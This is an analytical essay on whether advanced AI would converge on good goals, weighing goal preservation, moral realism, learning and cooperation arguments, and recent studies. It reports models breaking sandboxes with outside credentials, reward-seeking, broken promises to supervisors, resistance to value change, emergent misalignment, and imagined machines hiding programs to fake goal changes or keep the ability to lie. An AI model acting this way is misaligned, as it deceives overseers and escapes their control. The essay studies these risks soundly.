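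Goal preservation is also only a tendency, even in theory. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. According to the summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), these agents are biased toward preserving their desires but are not guaranteed to do so.

Internalism would provide another way around goal preservation. On this view, when the machine forms a belief about what is right, the belief itself brings a new motivation. If moral knowledge works this way, the inequality above does not protect the old goal, because the machine never judges the new goal by the old one.

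However, a paperclip maximizer might suspect that studying ethics would make it care less about paperclips, which would give it a good reason not to study ethics. Bostrom notes that agents do not always gain from more knowledge, and that they have no general reason to seek kinds of understanding that don't serve their goals. The machine would still need to know what people believe about right and wrong to predict their behavior, but it could treat those beliefs as facts about people, much as an atheist can be an expert on canon law.

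Moral truth can overcome a machine's goal preservation only if the machine can't avoid discovering it, or discovers it before realizing that doing so will change its goals. Unavoidable discovery is plausible if moral truth is as easy to see as simple arithmetic, but much less plausible if finding it takes years of careful argument.

### Does a rational agent have to keep its goals?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question goal preservation itself. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. They argue that means-rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has. The agent pursues the goal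 until it gives it up, and after that the goal is no longer one it has.

Readers of the forum LessWrong discussed the paper at length with Southan. One critic adapted an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She does not press it. According to the paper, she has never been irrational. The critic objects that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is rejecting a necessary means to it.

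The paper answers that it is not irrational to set oneself up to fail at a goal one will no longer have when the failure comes. But means-rationality requires taking the necessary means to one's goal, and Marian can see on the first day that keeping her goal is one of them. The critic seems right about any agent that cares how the future turns out, and not only about achieving whatever goals it has at the time. Suppose a machine wants to make as many paperclips as possible over its whole existence, and can make ten a day for two days. It makes 20 if it keeps its goal and ten if it switches to baking cakes on the second day, so switching is worse by the standard of its original goal.

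A debate unrelated to AI may offer another answer. Andreou (2023) reports the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment during it. A writer who always has a good reason to start the book tomorrow might be an example. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if she was not irrational at any moment. Haase objects that Tenenbaum's theory seems to make it instrumentally irrational to abandon all of one's particular ends. That may be an unwelcome result for a theory of human life, but a defender of goal preservation could accept it for a machine that has only one end.

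Even if Southan and colleagues are right, removing this one obstacle to convergence doesn't show that convergence is more likely. Their argument is about what rationality permits, and it does not predict that any machine will change its goals. They concede that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They also don't assume that moral realism is true or that a machine would choose its ends for good reasons. A benevolent machine would therefore be as free to take up paperclips as a paperclip maximizer would be to become benevolent.

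By itself, this favors drift. Häggström mentions the extreme case in which a system's goals never settle, so they never converge. Goals could also drift in a direction unrelated to morality. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a machine that evaluated each future moment by whatever goal it had at that moment would have reason to switch immediately to a goal very easy to achieve. Southan replies that the paper's argument does not depend on such agents.

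Someone who already accepted the Tall Order could make better use of the timing problem. Southan notes that an agent that believes an outcome is wrong might have a reason not to adopt goals that would lead it to bring that outcome about. So perhaps agents with no moral beliefs could let their goals drift, while agents with true moral beliefs would want to keep theirs. Over time, goals would then collect around the moral truth. But an agent with a sincere but mistaken moral belief would also want to keep its goals, and the argument depends mostly on the Tall Order, which has to explain why the drifting agents form true moral beliefs.

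### Bostrom's three escape routes

If Hume was right that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, that would support orthogonality. But Bostrom argues that orthogonality could be true even if some beliefs did motivate by themselves.

An agent could have other desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do (in the notation above, 0 < m < G). It could also become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Finally, an intelligent system could be so alien that it has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires, in which case a theory about how beliefs produce motivation would not apply to it.

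Any one of these is enough to save the orthogonality thesis, though none of them shows that the systems people build will have bad goals. The overriding desire is the most troubling for someone who relies on convergence, because such desires are common in people. Those who sincerely believe they should give more to charity, and feel some pull to do so, often spend the money on something else.

### What counts as a moral judgement

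Dung makes a more radical objection that applies even if a strong form of internalism is true. Internalists have long had to explain amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but feel no motivation to act on it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists usually accept that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice and be completely unmoved by it. They deny only that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. Perhaps the professor uses "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong", or has not really grasped the concept.

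Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what happens to a mind when it learns enough ethics. Bachelors are necessarily unmarried, but a bachelor can still get married and stop being one. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalism implies only that it was not making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung remarks is "not comforting".

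The objection also applies to *Against Coercion*, whose argument is about an AI that is a genuine moral agent. If a genuine moral agent must be moved by moral truth, the conclusion follows easily, but we still need to know whether a given machine is such an agent.

Weaker forms of internalism do no better. Conditional internalism holds that a moral judgement motivates someone only if she meets a further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and whether it would be practically rational depends on what practical rationality involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), some philosophers have argued that practical rationality is only a matter of taking suitable means to one's ends. A paperclip maximizer would then be practically rational, but we would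 still have to ask whether it makes sincere moral judgements. If practical rationality involves more than taking suitable means to one's ends, the machine might not have it.

Dung holds that amoralists' failure to make genuine moral judgements has nothing to do with their intelligence. A rationalist may disagree, because someone who is unmoved by the fact that something is wrong doesn't fully understand that fact. If so, a mind that surpassed us in every kind of understanding would have to be moved by such facts. The definition of a moral judgement doesn't resolve this disagreement.

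But defining superintelligence to require this fuller understanding doesn't rescue the prediction. A machine that lacks it may be just as good at designing weapons, even though it would no longer count as superintelligent. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care at all about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. He may well be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants, such as having all his dental work done on Tuesdays.

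The same is true of rationalism about reasons. Raz argues in *Instrumental Rationality* that having a goal does not in itself give anyone a reason to pursue it. On this view, a paperclip maximizer has no reason to make paperclips merely because it wants to, and presumably no reason to preserve that goal either. This would be a serious criticism of the machine, but it would affect the machine's behavior only if the machine responded to such reasons.

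The argument from moral truth does not link morality to the abilities that make a system dangerous. As Dung argues, undermining orthogonality requires showing that a system needs particular final goals in order to have, or learn, certain problem-solving abilities. A rationalist could meet this requirement by showing that any system able to plan, predict and persuade at a superhuman level must also respond to moral reasons, and Dung's argument about amoralists would not answer this. But that is a claim about how minds work and learn, so it needs evidence beyond the meaning of "ought".

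### If the Tall Order were true

If the Tall Order is true in full, every sufficiently intelligent system learns the moral truth and acts on it. This would hold however a system was trained, even if its builders were careless or malicious, because it depends on intelligence and not on design. But if "intelligence" has to include Müller and Cannon's ability to see that a goal is not worth having, the guarantee does not extend to machines that are dangerous without that ability.

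Reliability would be perfect within that range, since the Tall Order allows no exceptions. But our uncertainty about the Tall Order would not average out over many systems. If moral realism is false, the guarantee fails for all of them at once, as with the shared flaw in the example of the 20 systems. Häggström accordingly treats the Tall Order as lowering the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero.

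Convergence through moral truth gives little assurance that AI systems would converge before they become dangerous. "Sufficiently intelligent" does not specify a level, and a dangerous system could be far better than us at cyberattacks but no better at ethics. There is even less assurance that the resulting goals would be friendly to humans, because morally right goals are good for us only if the moral truth happens to favor us.

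## Convergence through learning and cooperation

Convergence could also happen without moral truth. Machines might acquire good goals because they need them to learn, or because they benefit from cooperating with others. Someone who sides with Hume against Kant can still accept either explanation.

### Learning about people

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) proposes that the capacity to respond well to evidence and the capacity to respond well to ethical features of a situation, such as harm or unfairness, need each other to develop fully. If they are entangled in this way, removing one would seriously damage the other, whereas ethics added to a finished intelligence as a separate part could be removed with the rest left intact.

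Railton's model is the way infants learn. An infant depends on the people around her, so she has to predict what they will do. She gets better at this by representing what they see, want and believe from their point of view, which is also much of what it takes to consider their interests. She also has to rely on people before she knows whether they are reliable, because she can only find out by relying on them. Railton calls this default trust, and experience gradually makes it more selective. In their second year, toddlers try to help strangers who are struggling with a task, without encouragement or reward. At three or four, they resist an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or does too much harm. Railton thinks machines could learn in a similar way without human feelings, starting with curiosity and default trust.

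Some of Railton's evidence comes from research on psychopaths, which found serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes for themselves as well as for others. These deficits help explain why psychopaths have trouble keeping to long-term plans, despite their popular image as cold but brilliant planners. If people who are insensitive to ethics also tend to plan badly, perhaps a machine that plans very well is unlikely to be insensitive to ethics.

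That would follow only if the connection holds outside the human brain. A single abnormality might make someone both callous and impulsive, and a machine need not have it. Railton also acknowledges exceptions among humans: people with Machiavellian personalities can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He replies that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is much easier than building one, and that no known society consists mainly of people who behave this way. This is plausible as a claim about what communities need, but a single exploiter can use the language and science that more cooperative people have already created, and so could a machine that learned from human writing.

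Railton also polled his students about runaway trolleys. In one case, you can save five workers by waving them off the track, but your wave will also lure another man into the trolley's path. Between 70 and 90 percent said you should wave. In another case, you can save the five only by beckoning a man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley, and 60 to 70 percent said you should not. Most students said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton suggests that our moral intuitions draw on general models of what people are like, which we also use to predict their behavior. The polls were informal, as he says, but if he is right, it would be hard to teach a machine to understand people without teaching it a good deal about ethics.

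### Does understanding bring motivation?

Dung can accept all of this. Dung reads Railton as claiming that systems will probably acquire moral abilities on the way to superintelligence, and replies that a system can understand morality without being motivated by it. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering moral questions and still care only about paperclips. The trolley polls are compatible with this reply, because a system could also use knowledge of what makes people trust someone to deceive them.

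But Railton's hypothesis is about action as well as understanding. Responding well to harm includes doing something about it, and default trust is a disposition to act in a certain way. If a learner needs such dispositions to become intelligent, then intelligence requires certain motives, which is the kind of thing Dung says a critic of orthogonality has to show. Dung leaves part of this question open. Developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward in a video game, including a pointless one, but nobody knows whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce a system that solves a broad range of complex real-world problems. If only a few kinds of reward could do this, general ability would place some limits on goals.

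Default trust does not seem to limit a machine's final goals very much. A machine could rely on people and help them because this was the best way to learn from them. Helping them would then be an instrumental goal, and the machine might stop once it had learned enough. For entanglement to produce lasting good goals, concern for others would have to become a final goal during learning and remain necessary for thinking well afterwards. Railton's evidence makes this a reasonable hypothesis about humans, but does not show that every capable learner would develop this way.

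### Knowing what is relevant

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes the stronger claim that no real-world intelligence can work without a rich set of values. Natural selection eliminates animals that eat poisonous berries. An animal that spits out anything bitter has an internal test that stands in for natural selection, rejecting the berry before the poison can kill the animal. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such tests vicarious selectors. They also direct an animal's attention to dangers and opportunities, so that it largely ignores the background. On this account, knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms survive.

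The paper argues that an agent without such filters would run into the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more possibilities. The paper concludes that a machine devoted to a single rigid goal could never be flexible enough to overpower humanity.

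Chess is an awkward example, however, because chess programs have a single goal and still beat the best human players. They examine a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, using estimates of which positions are promising. So an intelligent system needs a way to pick out what is relevant, but it can judge relevance by its own goal. The paper could answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules. A machine acting in the open world would need a much broader sense of what matters, but it could learn from us that frayed cables are dangerous and that customers dislike delays, and use this knowledge to make paperclips.

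The paper accepts that the biological premise does not carry over directly to trained systems. Unlike an organism, an AI system does not have to keep rebuilding its own body to survive, and people select AI systems for their usefulness. The paper therefore argues that AI has no inherent values, only preferences acquired from human writing and feedback. It predicts that these preferences will stop a language model from ever proposing human flesh as a raw material for paperclips. That may be right about models trained this way, but a different kind of training could produce a system with different preferences, and the history of life on Earth would give us no reason to expect otherwise.

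We may be lucky that the premise doesn't carry over fully. According to the same paper, natural selection promotes selfishness, and competition for resources gives animals a drive to dominate. If machines acquired their values as animals did, they might well have this drive too. Hall is more optimistic about evolution, arguing in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* that humans have become better because they have become smarter. Hall expects AIs to evolve "unselfish genes" and a morality superior to ours. But evolution can favor generosity or ruthlessness, depending on which helps an agent survive and multiply.

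Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, also start from biology but draw a more cautious conclusion. They divide human values into the drives we share with other mammals, such as attachment and play, the effects of human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. They suggest that designers could use the mammalian drives as a starting point for an AI that learns human values, because they see no reason to expect an arbitrary machine with human abilities to share our goals. In one of their examples, a household robot correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it for dinner, because its designers failed to give it goals that reflected what the pet meant to the family.

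### Agreement in conduct and agreement in goals

Cooperation could make machines behave well even if they learned nothing about ethics. But agents can cooperate without wanting the same things. Suppose one machine wants to make paperclips, another wants to make thumbtacks, and they agree to share a steel mill. Their conduct converges as long as both keep the agreement, but each would still rather have the whole mill. If they instead rewrote their goals so that both cared equally about paperclips and thumbtacks, their final goals would converge, and neither would have any reason to cheat.

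A convergence thesis is about final goals, but good conduct would also keep people safe for as long as it lasted. A machine that cooperates only for its own benefit will keep doing so while

T + R > S

Here T is what the machine expects to gain from continuing to trade, R is what it would expect to lose through retaliation if it attacked, and S is what it could seize, all measured by its own goal. As the machine becomes more capable, it may need less from others and have less to fear from them, which would lower T and R. It may also become able to seize more, which would raise S.

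Joshua Fox described this weakness in a talk on superintelligence and benevolence. According to Lincoln Cannon (not Müller's co-author) in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), Fox argued that instrumental benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward an agent. We may be unable to do this to a superintelligence.

Railton is more hopeful about bargaining. He argues that machines that can foresee harms and benefits and make commitments could negotiate terms with us, much as corporations and governments do. These are also powerful agents with their own goals, and we have learned to live with them, though imperfectly. Railton thinks humans would be more valuable to superintelligent machines as partners than as "peons or fodder", and that the machines should be able to recognize this, especially if they had developed while working with us.

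The comparison with corporations only partly supports his argument. Corporations need workers and customers and face punishment by courts, so T and R are both large. A company that needed neither, and that courts could not punish, would have much less reason to keep its agreements.

### Rewriting goals to win trust

A more lasting kind of cooperation is possible if machines can edit their own goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a machine might do this to make its promises believable, which is one of the exceptions to goal preservation. Suppose, to put numbers on one of their examples, that Alice can do a favor that lets a paperclip maximizer make 100 more paperclips, in return for a later reward that means making 30 fewer. After receiving the favor, the machine would make more paperclips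 by withholding the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the machine gets nothing. But if it visibly rewrites its goal so that it prefers losing 30 paperclips to breaking a promise, Alice agrees and the machine ends up 70 paperclips ahead.

Other agents can give a machine reason to change its final goal only if it cares how they treat it and they can see at least part of that goal. How much the goal changes depends on the number and power of the other agents. Miller and colleagues expect a machine far more powerful than everyone else to keep its original goal, and a machine that faces a few powerful agents to make some changes. Let p be the share of a machine's goal devoted to influencing other agents. When many equally advanced machines compete for resources they need to survive, Miller and colleagues predict that a machine with a slightly higher p than its neighbors will get slightly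 more resources. Unless the machines can agree on a limit to p and enforce it, competition pushes p toward 1, and the survivors end up with nearly the same final goal.

This would be real convergence, but on a goal suited to survival. Such a goal might include keeping promises to allies, but also a taste for revenge, which deters attackers, or a refusal to accept less than 80 percent of any deal. It might not include honesty. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if unsure. If everyone knows the machine cannot lie, it can announce that the castle is strong, but when the castle is weak, the attacker can infer this from its silence. The machine therefore loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows it can lie, the attacker learns nothing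 from what it says and always just raids the fields. A machine that minds the raids much less than losing the castle would prefer to remain able to lie.

The machines might not converge. An aggressive machine may do well against passive ones but badly against other aggressive ones, in which case a mixture of the two could be stable. A machine would also serve its old goal better if it could convince others that it had changed goals without actually doing so. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might hide a program that later restores the old goal. Others would know this was possible and trust the machine less, and humans would have to detect the program in a machine that might be much better at hiding things than they are at finding them.

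Even a sincere change of goal may not last. Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack machines, having adopted their shared goal, meet a third machine whose goal is more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal too. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from working together outweigh the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maximizer now aims to reduce the number of paperclips, although it agreed to every change. It could have prevented this by making itself refuse any later change that was worse by its first goal. Similarly, a machine that came to care about people in order to win their trust might later stop caring about them in order to win someone else's trust.

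In Häggström's example, a stronger machine captures a paperclip maximizer, which agrees to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems in return for a mountain of paperclips. This is good for ecosystems only because the stronger machine already had that goal. If its goal had been to make thumbtacks, the captive would have adopted that instead. The captive also needs some assurance that its captor will keep the bargain, because after the change neither machine will have any use for the paperclips.

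Häggström adds that the answer may depend on the machine's decision theory. The captive gives in under causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects, and under evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. It seems not to give in under functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if its choice also determined any prediction of that choice. Others have little reason to threaten an agent if they can predict that it won't give in. So two equally intelligent machines with the same goal might respond differently to the same offer.

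Some more exotic arguments for cooperation also rely on links between agents' choices. If two agents reason in the same way, each can expect the other to do what it does, so both may cooperate even if neither can punish the other. Carlsmith finds game-theoretic reasons for convergence harder to evaluate than moral ones, but notes that the incentives depend on an agent's circumstances and on its power relative to the agents whose behavior is correlated with its own. Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to count on such incentives to make AI systems much more powerful than we are kind to us. An AI system may also have little reason to think that our choices mirror its own.

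### Early learning, later bargaining

Timing is the strongest point of the entanglement argument. If a system has to become responsive to ethics in order to learn, it does so on the way to dangerous capability. That responsiveness would therefore matter for the systems that most concern Railton. According to Kiener's *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, these are partially intelligent systems already in use, such as those that power autonomous cars, rather than a future superintelligence.

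The scope of entanglement is less certain, because it may apply only to systems that learn as children do, by dealing with others whose help they need. Its reliability is also doubtful, since some clever people are Machiavellian. The result may not be friendly to humans, either. Railton observes that as infants learn about social relations, they also come to favor people they see as members of their own group. He thinks shared activities can help counteract this bias, but a machine might regard other machines as its group.

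Cooperation has a broader scope in one respect, since it could influence any agent that needs or fears others, whatever its design. But it works only among parties with bargaining power. The need to cooperate restrains a machine that could not win a fight with people, and this restraint weakens as the machine becomes able to do without them, which is when the catastrophe argument starts to apply. Several equally powerful machines might still restrain one another, but they would have little reason to include people in their agreement if people had nothing to offer. Neither learning nor cooperation would restrain a system that learned to understand people without caring about them and then no longer needed to bargain with them.

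## What the systems actually built show

How developers train AI and what they want it to do largely determine whether anyone is likely to build a system that understands people without caring about them.

### Possible, buildable and likely minds

Even if a mind with a certain goal is possible, people may not be able to build it, or may be unlikely to build it even if they can. Armstrong argues that a mind could have almost any goal, using the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that is essentially unbeatable at collecting reward. AIXI works with any reward, so it could pursue any goal that someone can measure, but no real computer could run it.

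Armstrong also describes a more practical design that combines two programs. One is an AI with human-level abilities that values its own survival above everything else. The other is a simple program that measures progress toward some goal, such as making paperclips, and erases the AI if progress is too slow. The AI would work hard at making paperclips, as a person might with a gun to their head. Anyone who could build human-level AI could perhaps build this system too, but it is hard to see why a company would want to.

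A convergence thesis about all possible minds is stronger than it has to be to defeat AI catastrophe arguments, because AIXI with a pointless reward would refute it without endangering anyone.

A thesis about ideally rational minds may not apply to any system people build. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. Even the largest models chose the option they ranked highest only a little over 60 percent of the time. A theorem about agents that always choose what they most prefer would not apply directly to these models.

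Language models also don't have a separate part that contains their goals. Armstrong notes that if an AI consisted of a planner and a typed-in goal, orthogonality would be trivially true, because anyone could type in a different goal. But in neural networks, the same training produces their abilities and whatever goals they have, so the two could be closely related in practice even if they are independent in principle.

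### Why trained systems might converge

Developers start by training a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. To predict it, the model has to learn a lot about what people want and disapprove of. Since the leading developers use much of the same text, their models may learn similar things.

Developers then train the model further to make it a useful product. Few customers would pay for an assistant that insults them or deletes their files, and a company whose model did serious harm would face lawsuits and bad publicity. Competing companies therefore have similar reasons to make their models helpful and harmless.

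These causes of convergence are easier to observe than moral truth, and they apply to the systems people build. But they have little to do with intelligence as such. A developer who used different text, or wanted a different product, could produce a model with different values. Human writing may also have less influence as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score.

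### Skill at pursuing almost any reward

Dung points out that developers can train a system to pursue almost any video-game reward, which is an argument for the independence of goals and intelligence. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the system, and developers can change it while keeping the same learning method. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely, which their developers did not intend.

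The reward does not always determine a system's final goal, even if having a goal is just a matter of behaving in a certain pattern, as Dung suggests. In a well-known experiment, an agent received a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Looking for the coin and running to the right therefore earned the same reward, and the agent happened to learn the wrong goal, which was to run to the right.

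Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 training sequences and tested them in over 250 environments unlike those they had trained in. Salient features of the environments partly influenced what the agents did. If such incidental features can influence an agent's goals, skill alone does not guarantee that the agent will have the intended goals.

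Goals can also diverge when the training is almost identical. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small language model score its own answers from 0 to 9, without telling it what to reward. Zhong ran this training 60 times with the same starting model and the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. The runs ended with noticeably different personas. Some models claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another said its answers deserved full marks.

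Zhong describes this as a toy project, and the model was far too weak to be dangerous. Commercial developers do not let a model choose its own reward, so their models are under much more pressure to converge. Still, the project suggests that a shared starting point may not be enough for convergence if nobody steers the training.

Dung's argument leaves open the question about broad real-world ability, and it may not apply to systems that learn mainly by predicting text. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that skill requires good goals, because skill does not require them in the cases we can examine most easily.

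### Do models' preferences become more alike?

The most direct evidence for convergence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who compared the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly showed each model two outcomes and asked which it preferred, swapping the order in case the model favored whichever came first.

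They then estimated how much each model valued each outcome. In their statistical model, the value of an outcome x varies around an average μₓ with variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the difference into a probability. If the average for x is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x about 84 percent of the time. When the formula fits a model's choices well, those choices are fairly consistent.

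The formula fitted larger models better, and those models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, such cycles appeared in fewer than 1 percent of the sets of three outcomes that the researchers sampled.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, even across model families. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. They suspect that the preferences converge because the models learn from overlapping text, but they did not test this by training models on different text.

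Part of the increase in similarity may come from larger models having clearer preferences. Suppose the underlying preferences of any two models have a correlation of 0.8. If 40 percent of the variation in small models' measured preferences is real and the rest is noise, their observed correlation will be about 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If 90 percent is real for large models, their observed correlation will be 0.72. The large models would look much more alike even though the underlying preferences had not converged. Mazeika and colleagues found that smaller models were more indifferent between outcomes, which makes this explanation plausible.

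Some of the preferences were also disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power through physical force, which is reassuring, but more opposed to having their values changed, as goal preservation would predict.

The study recorded only models' answers to questions, so it does not show that any model would sacrifice people to protect itself. But it does count against the view that models' preferences are random, which a careless reading of the orthogonality thesis might suggest, and against the view that greater capability reliably removes preferences hardly anyone would endorse.

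### Narrow training and broad changes

If good values came with capability, it should be hard to make a capable model's values much worse without also making it less capable. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) found that it could be surprisingly easy. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. None of the examples were about ethics or the future of humanity.

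The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It recommended dangerous activities and said that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, whereas the original model never did. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a security class, the effect largely disappeared. The code was equally bad in both cases, so the effect apparently depended on whether the assistant seemed to be deceiving someone.

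Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage from narrow training is broad but uneven. They could partly predict which questions the model would answer badly after this training from its internal activity beforehand. None of the other learning schedules they tried taught the narrow task as well while leaving the model much better behaved in general. A model's values therefore seem to depend on what it learned earlier as well as on the new examples.

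This result offers defenders of convergence some encouragement. Writing flawed code and having contempt for humanity have no logical connection, yet the model learned them together, perhaps because human writing associates them with the same sort of character. If values come in bundles like this, models may turn out in fewer ways than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and training a model to be honest about code might make it more decent in general. But 6,000 examples were enough to move a capable model toward a bundle that is evidently bad.

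### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores the model's work. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want.

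To separate them, the researchers gave models false beliefs about who wanted what. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader rewarded one style of code and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. If f is one of the two styles, the measure is

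gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the other party wants f

A large positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, though it worked less well on the one trained to please users.

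They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, increased during the run. In conflicts between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

In a similar experiment about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. This time the documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

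| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could look more or less honest than the early one, depending on what it believed about the grader. Someone who tested it only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty might conclude that more training had improved it.

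These results do not show that every model becomes a reward-seeker. The increase was weaker and less certain on some of the coding tests, and OpenAI does not release its models without safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, so two models could seek the grader's approval equally and still have different final goals.

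### An unwelcome kind of convergence

There are theoretical reasons to expect reward-seeking to become more common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring what makes a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

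Evolutionary biology offers a way to see why. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. Leaving out some details, it implies that

change in how common a trait is ∝ covariance(trait, reward)

A trait becomes more common if behavior that displays it tends to earn more reward, even if the trait does not cause the reward. The paper demonstrates this with a very simple system that rewarded actions only for their quality. Traits spread if they tended to accompany good actions and declined if they tended to accompany poor ones. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however useful it might have been.

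Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick for getting a high score. Only 1 percent of the training reinforces each trick, but all of it reinforces working out what the grader rewards, because that helps with every task. With only two kinds of task, half of the training would reinforce each trick, and the general strategy would have much less of an advantage.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a toy mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, sufficiently varied training can make it dominant, and the rarer it starts out, the more varied the training must be.

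A good goal, such as sincerely trying to do what developers want, is also useful in every kind of task, but less so when the grader makes mistakes. If the grader rewards the wrong behavior in 2 percent of tasks, a model with this goal loses points on those tasks, while a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward does not. Better graders would reduce this advantage, but only a perfect one would eliminate it.

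Training could also produce bad goals other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares reward-seeking with scheming, in which a model earns high scores only to protect some long-term goal of its own. Like a reward-seeker, a schemer has a single goal that applies everywhere, but it needs an extra step of reasoning to connect that goal to its score. Training might gradually remove this step if the model never needs it, leaving a model that simply pursues whatever training rewards.

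This is still largely theory, but if it is right, models from competing companies could come to share a final goal because they all went through long and varied training. This would be a full convergence thesis, and it would apply to the systems people build. The shared goal would be to score well, which is good for people only as long as someone is scoring the right things.

### Capability or training?

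Recent models from Anthropic seem to support a more hopeful view. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes how three of them behaved in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 was also better at finding software bugs than Mythos 5, its predecessor.

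We cannot separate the effects of capability and training by comparing successive products, because developers change both at once. Mythos 5.2's greater intelligence could have improved its behavior, but a company that sees its model leave a sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios also has a strong reason to train the next one not to.

Experiments that mainly change either a model's intelligence or its values are more informative. Højmark and colleagues followed a single model through a training run meant to make it more capable, without safety training, and its honesty came to depend more on what it thought the grader wanted. Betley and colleagues made a model's values worse by training it on a small set of examples that did nothing to make it more intelligent.

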